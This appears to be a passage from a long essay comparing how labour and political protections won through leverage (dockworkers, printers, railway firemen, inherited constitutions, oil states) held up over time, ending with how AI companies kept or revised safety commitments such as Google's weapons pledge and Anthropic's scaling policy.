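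The employers' new freedom lasted much longer than the fund. In a letter about an automation project at the Port of Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) still cited the 1960 agreement as part of a long tradition of accepting new technology.

### New York's newspaper printers

New York's printers set newspapers on Linotype machines, which cast each line of type in hot metal. By the early 1970s, computers and photographic typesetting could do the job with far fewer people. The printers struck at the Daily News in May 1974 and found that the paper could print two million copies a day without them, according to an account quoted by History of Information.

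Two months later the union's members won a guarantee of jobs for life. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* dates the deal to 29 July 1974 and reports that it covered 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times. The deal let the publishers automate typesetting completely. Union members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to TIME's *New York Goes Modern*. The Times printed its last issue set on Linotype machines in July 1978.

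The printers got a surprising amount, given that the Daily News had managed without them. The publishers may have wanted to avoid a long fight, since the printers' union leader, Bertram Powers, had led a 114-day newspaper strike in 1962–63. They also knew roughly what the guarantee would cost, because no new printers could join it.

A New York printer aged 30 in 1974 would not turn 65 until 2009, so the guarantee had to survive several later contracts. A settlement in Detroit suggests that such promises kept their legal force. The printers' union there, by then part of the Communications Workers of America, settled a long dispute that had begun with a strike in the 1990s. About 90 printers still had lifetime guarantees, and the newspapers offered them $70,000 each to retire early. The newspapers would have had little reason to make this offer if they could have ignored the guarantees. This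 doesn't prove that every New York printer kept his job until retirement.

In *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, Freeman (2021) looks at five groups of New York workers, including printers and dockworkers, between the mid-1950s and the late 1960s. Their unions had some success in protecting members' jobs but less in keeping such jobs for the next generation.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

The fireman on a steam locomotive shovelled coal and tended the fire. In October 1936, when American railways had very few diesels, the firemen's union asked for a national rule requiring a fireman on every locomotive. The railways largely agreed in February 1937, but exempted some commuter trains and light yard engines.

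The promise seemed likely to cost the railways little, because they then had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives, and six of the nine railways on the negotiating committee had no diesels. The railways gave these figures decades later to Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), a panel President Reagan appointed to examine the dispute.

By about 1960 diesels had replaced steam, and the promise had become very expensive. In 1962 a presidential commission recommended that railways stop hiring firemen for freight and yard work. The railways accepted the recommendation but the unions rejected it, and by the next summer a national strike was close. Congress responded by passing a law that imposed compulsory arbitration, the first to do so to prevent a national rail strike, according to Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), a presidential panel.

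The arbitrators gave their decision in November 1963. They rejected the charge that firemen did nothing useful, but found that hardly any freight or yard diesels needed one. The union could choose 10 per cent of the jobs to keep. What happened to each man depended mostly on how long he had served:

- Men with two years' service or less received severance pay and left.
- Those with between two and ten years could stay, but the railway could move them to a comparable job with their earnings guaranteed for five years.
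- Men with more than ten years kept the right to work in engine service.

Congress had limited the award to two years. In that time the railways cut about 18,000 jobs, some 60 per cent of those the award covered. When it expired in 1966, the union argued that the old rules applied again. The courts ruled that the railways could cut no more jobs under the award, but that the earlier cuts stood until the two sides negotiated a change.

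A 1972 agreement kept firemen mainly for passenger trains and as trainee engineers, and the union believed this settled the matter for good. But in 1985 the railways asked to end the job. About 5,000 firemen's jobs were left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. The firemen had by then merged with other railway workers into one union, in which each craft could veto a national agreement. Firemen's representatives vetoed the deal by 46 votes to 43, although every other craft had approved it.

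Emergency Board No. 208 was unsympathetic, observing that few labour agreements are meant to be "changed nevermore". It recommended ending the job as the remaining firemen left, and the railways and the union settled on broadly those terms later that year.

The fireman's job had survived for 22 years after the arbitrators found it mostly unnecessary. Usefulness alone would have left the firemen with almost no leverage, but they could still help to stop the trains. That power kept many of them employed for decades, and it was also why Congress stepped in.

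### Britain's National Dock Labour Scheme

British dockers used to turn up each morning in the hope of a day's work. The National Dock Labour Scheme, which began in 1947, was meant to end this insecurity. Only registered dockers could do dock work in the ports it covered, and an employer who used anyone else without permission committed a crime. Boards with equal numbers of union and employer members controlled the register. From 1967, registered dockers had permanent jobs.

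Containers then reduced the need for dockers, but employers could not dismiss registered men without the boards' agreement, so in practice they had to pay men to leave. Hansard (1988), the record of parliamentary proceedings, shows that 3,006 dockers took severance in 1969 at an average of about £1,700 each. In 1980 the average was about £8,400, though prices had risen almost fourfold. By 1987 a docker with 15 years' service could get £25,000 and a pension.

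The register shrank from 81,000 men in 1955 to 11,000 in 1986, according to government papers. One of these papers, *National Dock Labour Scheme* (Norgrove, 1987), describes a meeting between Margaret Thatcher and her ministers. The transport secretary said at the meeting that the scheme would never wither away, because every new docker would have the same rights. The shipping executive Jeffrey Sterling was less sure, saying that about 1,100 men had left the previous year and only 24 had joined.

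The ministers also discussed the damage a strike would do. Some argued that it would do less harm than before because the scheme's ports had become less important. According to an official paper, a good deal of cargo had moved to ports outside the scheme during strikes in 1984. Sterling advised acting in summer, when the ports were quiet. These papers are unusually direct evidence that a government weighed a group's declining leverage before removing its protection.

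In April 1989 the employment secretary, Norman Fowler, told parliament that the scheme was "a total anachronism". Michael Meacher replied for the opposition that productivity in the scheme's ports had risen by 700 per cent in twenty years, and he blamed "Thatcherite dogma" (Hansard 1989). The government's general hostility to union privileges helps explain why it wanted to abolish the scheme, and the lower cost of a strike helps explain why it thought it could.

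The *Dock Work Act 1989* ended the National Dock Labour Scheme on the day it became law, 3 July. An official strike began about a week later and collapsed within three weeks. Dockers who lost their jobs could receive up to £35,000, with the government and the employer each paying half.

Officials had assumed that about 2,000 dockers would lose their jobs over four years. By 13 October employers had made 3,938 of the 9,221 dockers redundant, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1989). By March 1991 about three quarters had gone, the same minister said in Hansard (1991).

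Hansard (1989) records that employers of 93 per cent of the scheme's dockers had given assurances that they would not return to casual labour. Some twenty years later, the port operator at Great Yarmouth planned to replace its last 11 dockers with casual workers. The Great Yarmouth Mercury's *MP urges government back dockers* reports the local MP's complaint that the government had promised this would not happen. The dockers there had only an assurance to rely on, though one small port proves little about the rest.

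### Hollywood and the US East Coast docks

Recent agreements have tried to control how employers use machines. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the resulting contract, AI could not count as a writer, and its output could not reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios could not make writers use AI and had to tell them if they gave them AI-generated material. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on the writers' scripts.

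The actors' contract of the same year required studios to get actors' consent before making digital copies of them, and to pay for using the copies. Studios that wanted to use wholly artificial performers had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. The writers' contract expired on 1 May 2026 and the actors' on 30 June 2026, so both unions had to negotiate again less than three years later, when AI was far more capable.

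East Coast dockworkers struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract in February 2025. The contract raises pay by about 62 per cent over its term and continues an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and equipment. Employers can still introduce partly automated machinery, subject to job protections. The contract is in force in late 2026 and runs until 30 September 2030.

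### Protecting named people or a type of job

The table compares the six sets of terms.

| Agreement | Who it protected | What the workers got | What employers could do with machines | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US West Coast docks, 1960 | Men fully registered at the time | $29 million fund and a wage guarantee | Use them freely, within limits on safety and workload | Fund period ended in 1966; no layoffs by 1979 |
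| New York newspapers, 1974 | 1,785 printers and substitutes | Jobs for life | Automate typesetting completely | Linotype gone by 1978 at the Times |
| US railway firemen, 1937 | Anyone in the job | A fireman on most diesels | Run diesels, but with a fireman | Cut from 1964, phased out after 1985 |
| British docks, 1947 | Anyone on the register, including new entrants | Sole right to do dock work; permanent jobs from 1967 | Use containers, but with registered dockers | Abolished in 1989 |
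| Hollywood, 2023 | Writers and actors under union contracts | Rules on credit, consent, disclosure and pay | Use AI within those rules | Contracts expired in 2026 |
| US East Coast docks, 2025 | Dockworkers under the union contract | Higher pay and a ban on full automation | Add partly automated machinery | In force until 2030 |

A guarantee for named people costs the employer less each year as they retire, whereas a guarantee for a type of job can cost money forever. Suppose each costs 1 in its first year, and money a year away is worth 90 per cent as much as money today. If the job guarantee is permanent, it costs a total of 10 in today's money. The guarantee for named people costs about 5.3 if a tenth of them leave each year.

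After ten years, the employer would still save 10 by ending the permanent guarantee but only about 1.8 by ending the other, which may not be worth a strike or a lawsuit. This may be why the railways kept trying to cut the firemen's jobs, while Detroit's newspapers offered their last guaranteed printers a voluntary deal.

Officials in both countries saw the advantage of limiting protection to existing workers. In 1970 Emergency Board No. 177 proposed protecting existing firemen but giving new employees no firemen's rights. British ministers considered closing the dock register to new workers, but some expected this to cause as much disruption as abolishing the scheme.

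Rules on AI would resemble the firemen's guarantee more than the printers'. The public will still need protection after today's researchers retire, so a company's gain from dropping a costly rule would not shrink as those researchers left. Someone would have to enforce the rule for as long as the public needed it.

### Payment now or later

The West Coast dockworkers received most of what they had bargained for within six years, while they could still disrupt the ports. The money went into a fund that the employers did not control alone. A lifetime job guarantee, by contrast, depends on the employer surviving and on someone being able to enforce it for decades.

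But when payment is made up front, both sides must agree on a price for a change they do not yet understand. In 1960 nobody knew how completely containers would change the docks, and the fund did not grow when employers saved more than expected. East Coast dockworkers have instead received a royalty on containerised cargo since the early 1960s, so their income rises as containers carry more. This reduces the risk that workers accept too little, but employers must keep paying long after the machines are in place.

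An employer may also have to pay workers to give up a guarantee. Britain's taxpayers spent over £420 million, in 1989 prices, on severance for dockers before the government abolished the National Dock Labour Scheme. The government expected abolition itself to cost about another £135 million, according to Hansard (1990). The dockers lost their protection, but many left with far more money than an ordinary worker would have received.

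### Paying workers without limiting the machines

The West Coast dockworkers and the New York printers gave up control over machinery in return for income. A similar deal that gave AI researchers a salary for life could succeed completely for them and still leave the company free to automate their work as fast as it liked. It might even make automation easier, because the people best able to slow it would have less reason to object.

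Dockworkers who gave up their work rules for money bore much of the loss themselves, though later workers were also affected and had no say. AI researchers would be bargaining over risks that fall mostly on people outside the company, so while they can accept money for their own cooperation, they have no right to accept it on behalf of everyone else.

The firemen and the British dockers limited what employers could do by setting who had to be on a locomotive or who could handle cargo. These limits governed staffing and left employers to decide what to build, and legislators eventually helped remove both. The German workers' board seats gave them a say in a much wider range of decisions. Hollywood's contracts come closer to limiting AI itself, but they bind only the companies that signed them and last only a few years.

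Workers who ask for a limit on safety grounds may also struggle to persuade others that safety is their real concern. In 1970 the firemen's union presented accident statistics and medical evidence to show that trains were more dangerous without firemen. The railways disputed the figures, and Emergency Board No. 177 found the new evidence too weak to justify restoring the jobs. The witnesses' own jobs were at stake, so their motives were easy to suspect. AI researchers would be more convincing if they asked for limits that did not also protect their pay, and if people outside the company could check their evidence.

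The agreements also differ over what happens during a dispute. On the West Coast, if the two sides could not agree on how many men a new method needed, the employers could use their own number while the case went to arbitration. An arbitrator could usually correct a mistake by adding men later. American railway law barred both sides from changing the disputed conditions while a presidential panel investigated and for 30 days after it reported. Of the two rules, only the railway one would stop an AI company from taking an irreversible step, such as publishing a model that others could copy, before an arbitrator could consider it.

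## Statistical studies across many countries

Historians tend to remember agreements that went badly wrong or surprisingly well. A dataset that covers every country also includes uneventful cases, such as a dictator who writes a constitution, retires and dies peacefully. Nobody has measured leverage directly across many countries, so researchers count things that should correlate with it, such as inherited constitutions, revolutions abroad, conscript armies and barrels of oil.

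### Dictators who wrote their own protection

A dictator who agrees to free elections faces a commitment problem, because the opposition may promise him safety and then prosecute him once it is in power. Some political scientists therefore dismissed pacts between dictators and their opponents as unenforceable. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) tested that view on 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. In 54 of them, the new democracy began under a constitution that a dictatorship had written.

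Five of the 54 outgoing rulers (9 per cent) suffered exile, prison or death within a year of losing office, compared with 14 of the other 59 (24 per cent). An inherited constitution lowers the chance of punishment by 15 percentage points in the simplest statistical model, and by 19 points in a model that allows for wars and international crises.

A strong dictator can both impose a constitution and scare off prosecutors, so the constitution itself may have no effect. Albertus and Menaldo tried to address this problem with *instrumental variables*, which are factors that should affect a ruler's fate only by making an inherited constitution more likely. They used the age of the country's state institutions and whether its legislature had real power over the executive under the dictatorship.

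The results have the same direction, but most of the estimated reductions lie between 0.9 and 1.4, where 1 would mean going from certain punishment to none. A probability cannot fall by more than 1, so the size of these estimates means little. Their direction depends on an assumption that is hard to check, since an old and orderly state might spare its former rulers for reasons unrelated to the constitution.

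The study also covers only the first year after a leader leaves office, so it counts South Korea's Chun Doo-hwan and Turkey's Kenan Evren as unpunished. Chun left office in 1988 and went to prison in 1995. A court sentenced him to death the next year, though he later received a pardon. Evren led Turkey's 1980 coup, and the constitution his regime wrote in 1982 gave the coup's leaders immunity. Voters removed that clause in 2010, and in 2014 a court sentenced Evren, then 96, to life in prison.

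Albertus and Menaldo's 2018 book, *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, covers a longer period, from 1800 to 2006. In that time, democracies scrapped 26 of the constitutions they had inherited from dictatorships and weakened the old elite's advantages in another 12 through major amendments. They never amended 36, although they later scrapped some of these. Major reform usually came after the old regime's leading figures had died, when their successors found it harder to act together. In Chile it came a year before General Pinochet died and 15 years after he gave up the presidency, when a 2005 amendment abolished the unelected Senate seats his constitution had created.

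Reform also needs pressure from outside the old elite. In a newspaper article quoted in Democracy Digest's *Why so many democracies are breaking down*, Albertus and Menaldo say reform tends to follow a crisis, when disaffected members of the elite back mass protest.

### Why the pacts hold, and for whom

These findings are a real challenge to the claim that nobody can enforce such a pact. Albertus and Menaldo give four reasons why a democracy might leave a one-sided constitution alone:

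- Its opponents struggle to assemble a coalition large enough to change it.
- The army and the old elite can treat any breach as a signal to resist together.
- A government that ignores one part of the constitution weakens its own authority under the rest.
- The old elite can use its privileges to acquire more money and influence, which it then uses to defend those privileges.

Myanmar shows how much the army can matter. Its generals wrote a constitution that reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for soldiers, enough to block any amendment. Aung San Suu Kyi's party won the 2015 election by a landslide but could not amend the constitution without the soldiers' votes. After it won again in 2020, the generals seized power.

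If machines replaced people as both soldiers and workers, those people would have no army behind them and perhaps little money. The difficulty of forming a coalition against them and a government's fear of undermining its own authority could still protect them, but the dataset cannot show whether that would be enough. Albertus and Menaldo do list weak rulers who escaped punishment under an inherited constitution, such as B. J. Habibie in Indonesia, and strong rulers who had no such constitution and were punished, such as Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines. But Habibie was weak only as an individual, since Indonesia's army and its former ruling party were still powerful when he left office.

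*Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) provides more direct evidence that protection weakens as power shifts. It studies constitutions adopted or put into effect under democracy between 1900 and 2015, and argues that a constitution agreed by several political forces restrains the government more because each force can help enforce the limits. As the leverage account predicts, the study finds that this benefit is greatest in the constitution's early years, when the balance of power among the founders tends to be stable.

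### How long constitutions last

A constitutional protection can fail because the whole constitution ends. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tracked 792 national constitutions from 1789 to 2006. They counted a constitution as ended when a country suspended it, or replaced it without following the amendment procedure it set out.

The average constitution lasted 17 years. About half had ended by the age of 18, and only 19 per cent reached 50. Averages ranged from about 10 years in Africa and 12 in Latin America to 32 in western Europe. Constitutions were most likely to end at around 10 and 35 years old, and the risk did not level off until they were nearly 50. Those written after the First World War lasted 12 years on average, compared with 21 for earlier ones.

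Coups and defeat in war make a constitution more likely to be replaced, but its design seems to matter too. A constitution that is fairly easy to amend has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, while one that is fairly hard to amend has a 13 per cent chance. If the risk is constant, that means about 0.7 per cent of the easier ones and 4 per cent of the harder ones are replaced each year. Giving courts the power to review laws cuts the yearly risk of replacement by about 43 per cent. Approval by the public or an elected convention helps in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a referendum may mean very little.

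Elkins and colleagues' explanation is that a leader who cannot adapt a constitution has more reason to get rid of it. They admit that the US Constitution does not fit this explanation. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, a chapter of their 2009 book, they compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite smoking.

Elkins and colleagues measured how long constitutions survived, not how long particular protections in them did, so their finding about amendments doesn't imply that protections should be easy to change. A constitution may survive because people can take things out of it. India removed the princes' payments from its constitution, which is still in force. Stable countries may also be more willing to adopt flexible rules, in which case the flexibility is partly a result of stability.

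A protected group would do better with a document that people can amend in most respects but that has a stricter rule for the few clauses the group cares about. Germany's parliament, for example, has amended the Basic Law of 1949 dozens of times by two-thirds majorities, but has no power to remove its guarantee of human dignity.

### Revolutions abroad and the vote at home

In the franchise model, elites extend the vote when they fear a revolution. This is hard to test by counting a country's riots, because whatever causes them may also cause reform. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) instead counted revolutions in other European countries. A Danish reformer could not have caused a revolution in Paris, but news of one could make the Danish king fear a revolution at home. In March 1848, days after fighting broke out in Vienna and Berlin, he offered his subjects a liberal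 constitution.

The main sample covers 12 western European countries between 1820 and 1938. An additional revolution abroad raised the share of adults of the relevant sex who could vote by just under 2 percentage points that year, and raised the odds of a major voting reform by 108 per cent. The effect was stronger when the revolution was closer, as we would expect if fear was the cause. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a later summary of several studies by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, gives a lower figure of 75 per cent for the increase in the odds of reform.

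Aidt and Jensen also report a long-run effect of about 33 percentage points on the share of men with the vote, but this is the effect of one extra revolution abroad every year, indefinitely. In their equation, each year's franchise carries over about 94 per cent of the previous year's, so a yearly effect of 2 points eventually adds up to 2 divided by 0.06, or about 33. The effect of a single revolution starts at 2 points and shrinks by about 6 per cent a year.

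Aidt and colleagues find a similar pattern in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, using droughts to isolate the effect of riots. Riots brought on by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. They also quote an objection from the economist Roger Congleton, who points out that countries passed these reforms through their existing legal procedures and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing. Passing reforms legally does not rule out fear as a motive, but the failed demonstrations suggest fear alone was not enough.

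This research covers how people win the vote, which is its main weakness as evidence on whether protections last. In their study of when reforms happened, Aidt and Jensen drop a country from the data after it reaches universal male suffrage or falls into dictatorship, so the results cannot show whether voters kept what they had won.

### Conscription and the vote

Aidt and Jensen also found some support for Ferejohn and Rosenbluth's argument that rulers traded rights for soldiers. Being at war added 3.5 to 4.2 percentage points to the franchise in their yearly model, but had no clear effect on the timing of major reforms. They had no usable figures on army size for the early nineteenth century, so they tested the effect of war, not conscription. Using worldwide data going back to the Napoleonic wars, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Martial Origins of Democracy* that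 conscription itself was linked to extensions of the vote.

Individual countries often don't fit the statistical pattern. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. Britain did not introduce conscription until 1916, when more than half of its men could already vote.

Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, the United States ended its draft in 1973, and France, Spain, Italy and Germany followed between 1997 and 2011. None of them then narrowed the franchise, which suggests that military service was not all that protected the vote. In 1971 the United States lowered the voting age to 18, largely because it was sending 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam, and it kept the lower age after the draft ended. Britain made the same change in 1969, nine years after its last call-up, so conscription was not the reason there.

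This is encouraging, but these states had lost only one of their reasons to need their people. They still needed workers and taxpayers, and voters were by then a majority who could punish any party that tried to disenfranchise them.

The high taxes on the rich that once accompanied the right to vote did not last as well as the right itself. Scheve and Stasavage (2016), in *Taxing the Rich*, studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments taxed the rich most heavily during and after wars fought by mass armies. They argue that when a state conscripted ordinary men, people could fairly demand that the rich sacrifice something too. The top rate of US income tax fell from 91 per cent in the late 1950s to 28 per cent in 1988, and Britain's top rate on earnings fell from 83 per cent in 1978 to 40 per cent in 1988. The end of mass armies is at most part of the explanation,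 because money had also become easier to move abroad and many politicians had come to think high rates harmful.

### Oil and rulers who stop needing taxpayers

Oil is a closer parallel to what people fear from AI, because it can fund a government without much help from its citizens. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and region. He found evidence that oil governments taxed their people lightly, spent freely to keep them content and paid for larger security forces.

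Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo thought such comparisons between countries were misleading. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and it was undemocratic before oil was discovered there. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with its own past. Countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some results suggested that they became more democratic.

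If oil money keeps a dictator in power who would otherwise have fallen, comparing the country with its own past will show no change, because it is a dictatorship both before and after. Haber and Menaldo tried to deal with this by comparing oil producers with the trend among their neighbours.

Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry, and prices soared. Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after this change. Their account fits the theory better than a constant effect would, because a ruler can stop needing taxpayers only when the oil money reaches the treasury. But it relies on a few decades of data, and they proposed the date of the break after seeing Haber and Menaldo's results.

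Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) studied oil discoveries instead of oil income, since a government has more control over how much oil it pumps than over how much lies underground. Tsui estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, leaves a country almost 20 percentage points less democratic after thirty years than it would have been on its earlier trend. On balance, the evidence supports Ross's view that oil has helped dictators stay in power since the 1970s, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

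### Whether it helps to have democracy first

These studies can also provide the most direct statistical test of whether timing matters. If protections last longer when people secure them before a ruler stops needing taxpayers, oil should do less harm in countries that are already democratic.

Two large studies found that resource wealth affected dictatorships more than democracies. *The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014) used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Greater dependence on resource income made dictatorships less likely to become democracies but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2016) examined what happened when the world price of a country's main export commodity rose. Democracies did not change, but dictatorships became more repressive, especially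 the less secure ones.

Both results are hard to separate from the effect of wealth, because most long-lived democracies are rich, and rich democracies rarely collapse with or without oil. The studies also classify countries by whether they were democracies when the money arrived, not by whether democracy came before oil. Venezuela was a major oil exporter for decades before it became a lasting democracy in 1958, but the studies count it as a democracy because it was one when oil prices soared in the 1970s.

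Venezuela also complicates the theory. Thad Dunning, in *Crude Democracy* (2008), argues that oil money helped Venezuelan democracy for a time, because a government with oil can spend on the poor without taxing the rich, who then have less reason to back a coup. This protection weakened as oil income fell in the 1980s and 1990s. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998 and replaced the constitution a year later, and Venezuela has since become a dictatorship.

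Very few countries provide a clean test, because a country must have been a democracy before it came to rely heavily on resource income. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were democracies before their large oil or gas finds, but those finds never supplied enough revenue for their governments to stop depending on ordinary taxpayers.

| Country | Democratic elections before the money | Large resource income | What happened |
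|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | All men could vote from 1898, women from 1913 | Oil and gas from the 1970s | Remains a stable democracy |
| Botswana | From independence in 1966 | Diamonds from the 1970s | The same party governed until it lost in 2024 and stepped down |
| Timor-Leste | From 2001 | Oil and gas from the mid-2000s | Several peaceful changes of government |
| Guyana | From 1992 | Oil from 2020 | Took five months to settle the 2020 election; still holds elections |

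All four are still democracies, as one would expect if democracy is safer when it comes first. But together they have only about ten million people. Timor-Leste held its first free election only a few years before the money arrived, and Guyana has produced oil for less than seven years. Guyana's 2020 election is a warning, because the governing party gave up power only after a recount, court cases and pressure from abroad.

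Norway is by far the best example. Its constitution dates from 1814 and is the second oldest still in force, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). When companies made the first big oil find in 1969, the country already had competitive parties, independent courts and voters used to removing governments. Parliament created a fund for the oil money in 1990, and since 2001 governments have followed a rule to spend roughly the fund's expected return and leave the rest invested. The rule is only a guideline, so it depends on the parties' continued support and voters' ability to punish a government that abandons it.

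But Norwegians went on paying high income and sales taxes while the oil money built up, so the state's dependence on them fell much less than the Saudi state's dependence on its people. Norway was also fairly rich and equal before it found oil, and either fact might have kept it democratic even if the oil had come first.

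## What AI companies did with commitments made under pressure

AI companies have made such commitments only since 2018, and every company in the record still needed its researchers. Hardly any of the promises had an outside enforcer. In the earlier inequality, *E* was close to zero from the start while *L* was high, so these episodes give some idea of what staff leverage can achieve alone.

### Google's pledge on weapons, 2018 to 2025

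In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. The next spring, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. A week later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms.

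The pledge had some effect. That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. But Google's managers decided what the principles meant and could rewrite them whenever they liked. Other contractors took over the work on Maven.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of ruled-out AI uses, six years and eight months after making the pledge. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win.

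Google's staff had lost leverage over the company in the meantime. The company cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel. Ordinary software staff had fewer other jobs to go to, and managers had become less tolerant of protest. Automation had little to do with the loss of leverage. Leading AI researchers, meanwhile, were in greater demand than ever.

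### OpenAI's computing promise and the staff revolt of 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to *alignment* research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, over the next four years. The promise helped OpenAI recruit for a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, and Jan Leike, though no protest had forced the company to make it. OpenAI did not say how much computing power the team would get each year, and nobody outside the company could check what it received.

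Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet broken the commitment, because three of the four years remained.

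The staff were in a much stronger position than that one team. On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

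These employees had more leverage than most of the groups in the historical cases because they were very hard to replace, acted almost unanimously and had another employer waiting. They used it to support the chief executive against the board, which alone had the formal power to remove him. That power had little effect once nearly everyone who did the work refused to accept the board's decision.

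The employees had understandable reasons for backing Sam Altman. The board barely explained why it had fired him, and it was not clear that the dispute was about safety. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But a plan that relies on researchers' leverage has to assume that they will want to restrain their company, and in 2023 most of OpenAI's staff used their leverage to demand Altman's return.

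### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set levels of dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and required stronger safeguards at each level. PC Gamer quotes the original text as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

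Anthropic (2026) says it hoped the policy would force its own teams to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and encourage other companies to do the same. Governments were also pressing companies to make commitments. Britain asked the leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit that November. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that eleven other companies now have frameworks like Anthropic's.

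Anthropic's promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was heading for a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025.

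Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Williams and Freund compare the old and new terms:

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | No training or deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe | No promise to pause |
| Safeguards already in place | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Stronger future safeguards | Required, unless rivals lack them | Recommended for the whole industry; Anthropic adopts them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
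| Protection against theft by the most capable states | Required at a higher level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Reports on each model | Adds an overall risk report every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The US government had shifted from safety rules towards competitiveness. One company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards alone, since the research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

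Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought admitting this was better than making a promise it would not keep. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could be very expensive. But they worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed the public and politicians in a way that a critical report would not, and Anthropic still mostly assesses its own work.

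The timing of Anthropic's policy change is more troubling than its content. According to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company said on 10 February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model could, the policy then in force required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had made a similar change in May 2025, narrowing its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders in the same month that the standard first took effect. Both changes have innocent explanations, since a company learns what a rule involves when it has to apply it. Even so, a rule that its author can edit is weakest when complying with it is about to become difficult.

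Later revisions have been smaller, and some have made the policy stricter. Version 3.1 states that Anthropic is still free to pause if it chooses. Version 3.2 lets the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board ask for outside review of the company's risk reports. Version 3.4, the ninth in less than three years, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic (2026), last updated on 2 December, lists it as the current version.

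Anthropic has also met some of its nonbinding goals. One was to find ways around its own safeguards more effectively than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. But the goal never required the company to stop doing anything.

In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had reached the remaining threshold for automated AI research, a conclusion it based mostly on what it expected of future models. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the policy then required better records of AI development, security research, tests of the models' alignment and published reports. Anthropic recommends stricter measures to the industry but says that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under the old policy, it would have had to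 show that its safeguards were adequate, invoke the exception or stop.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026

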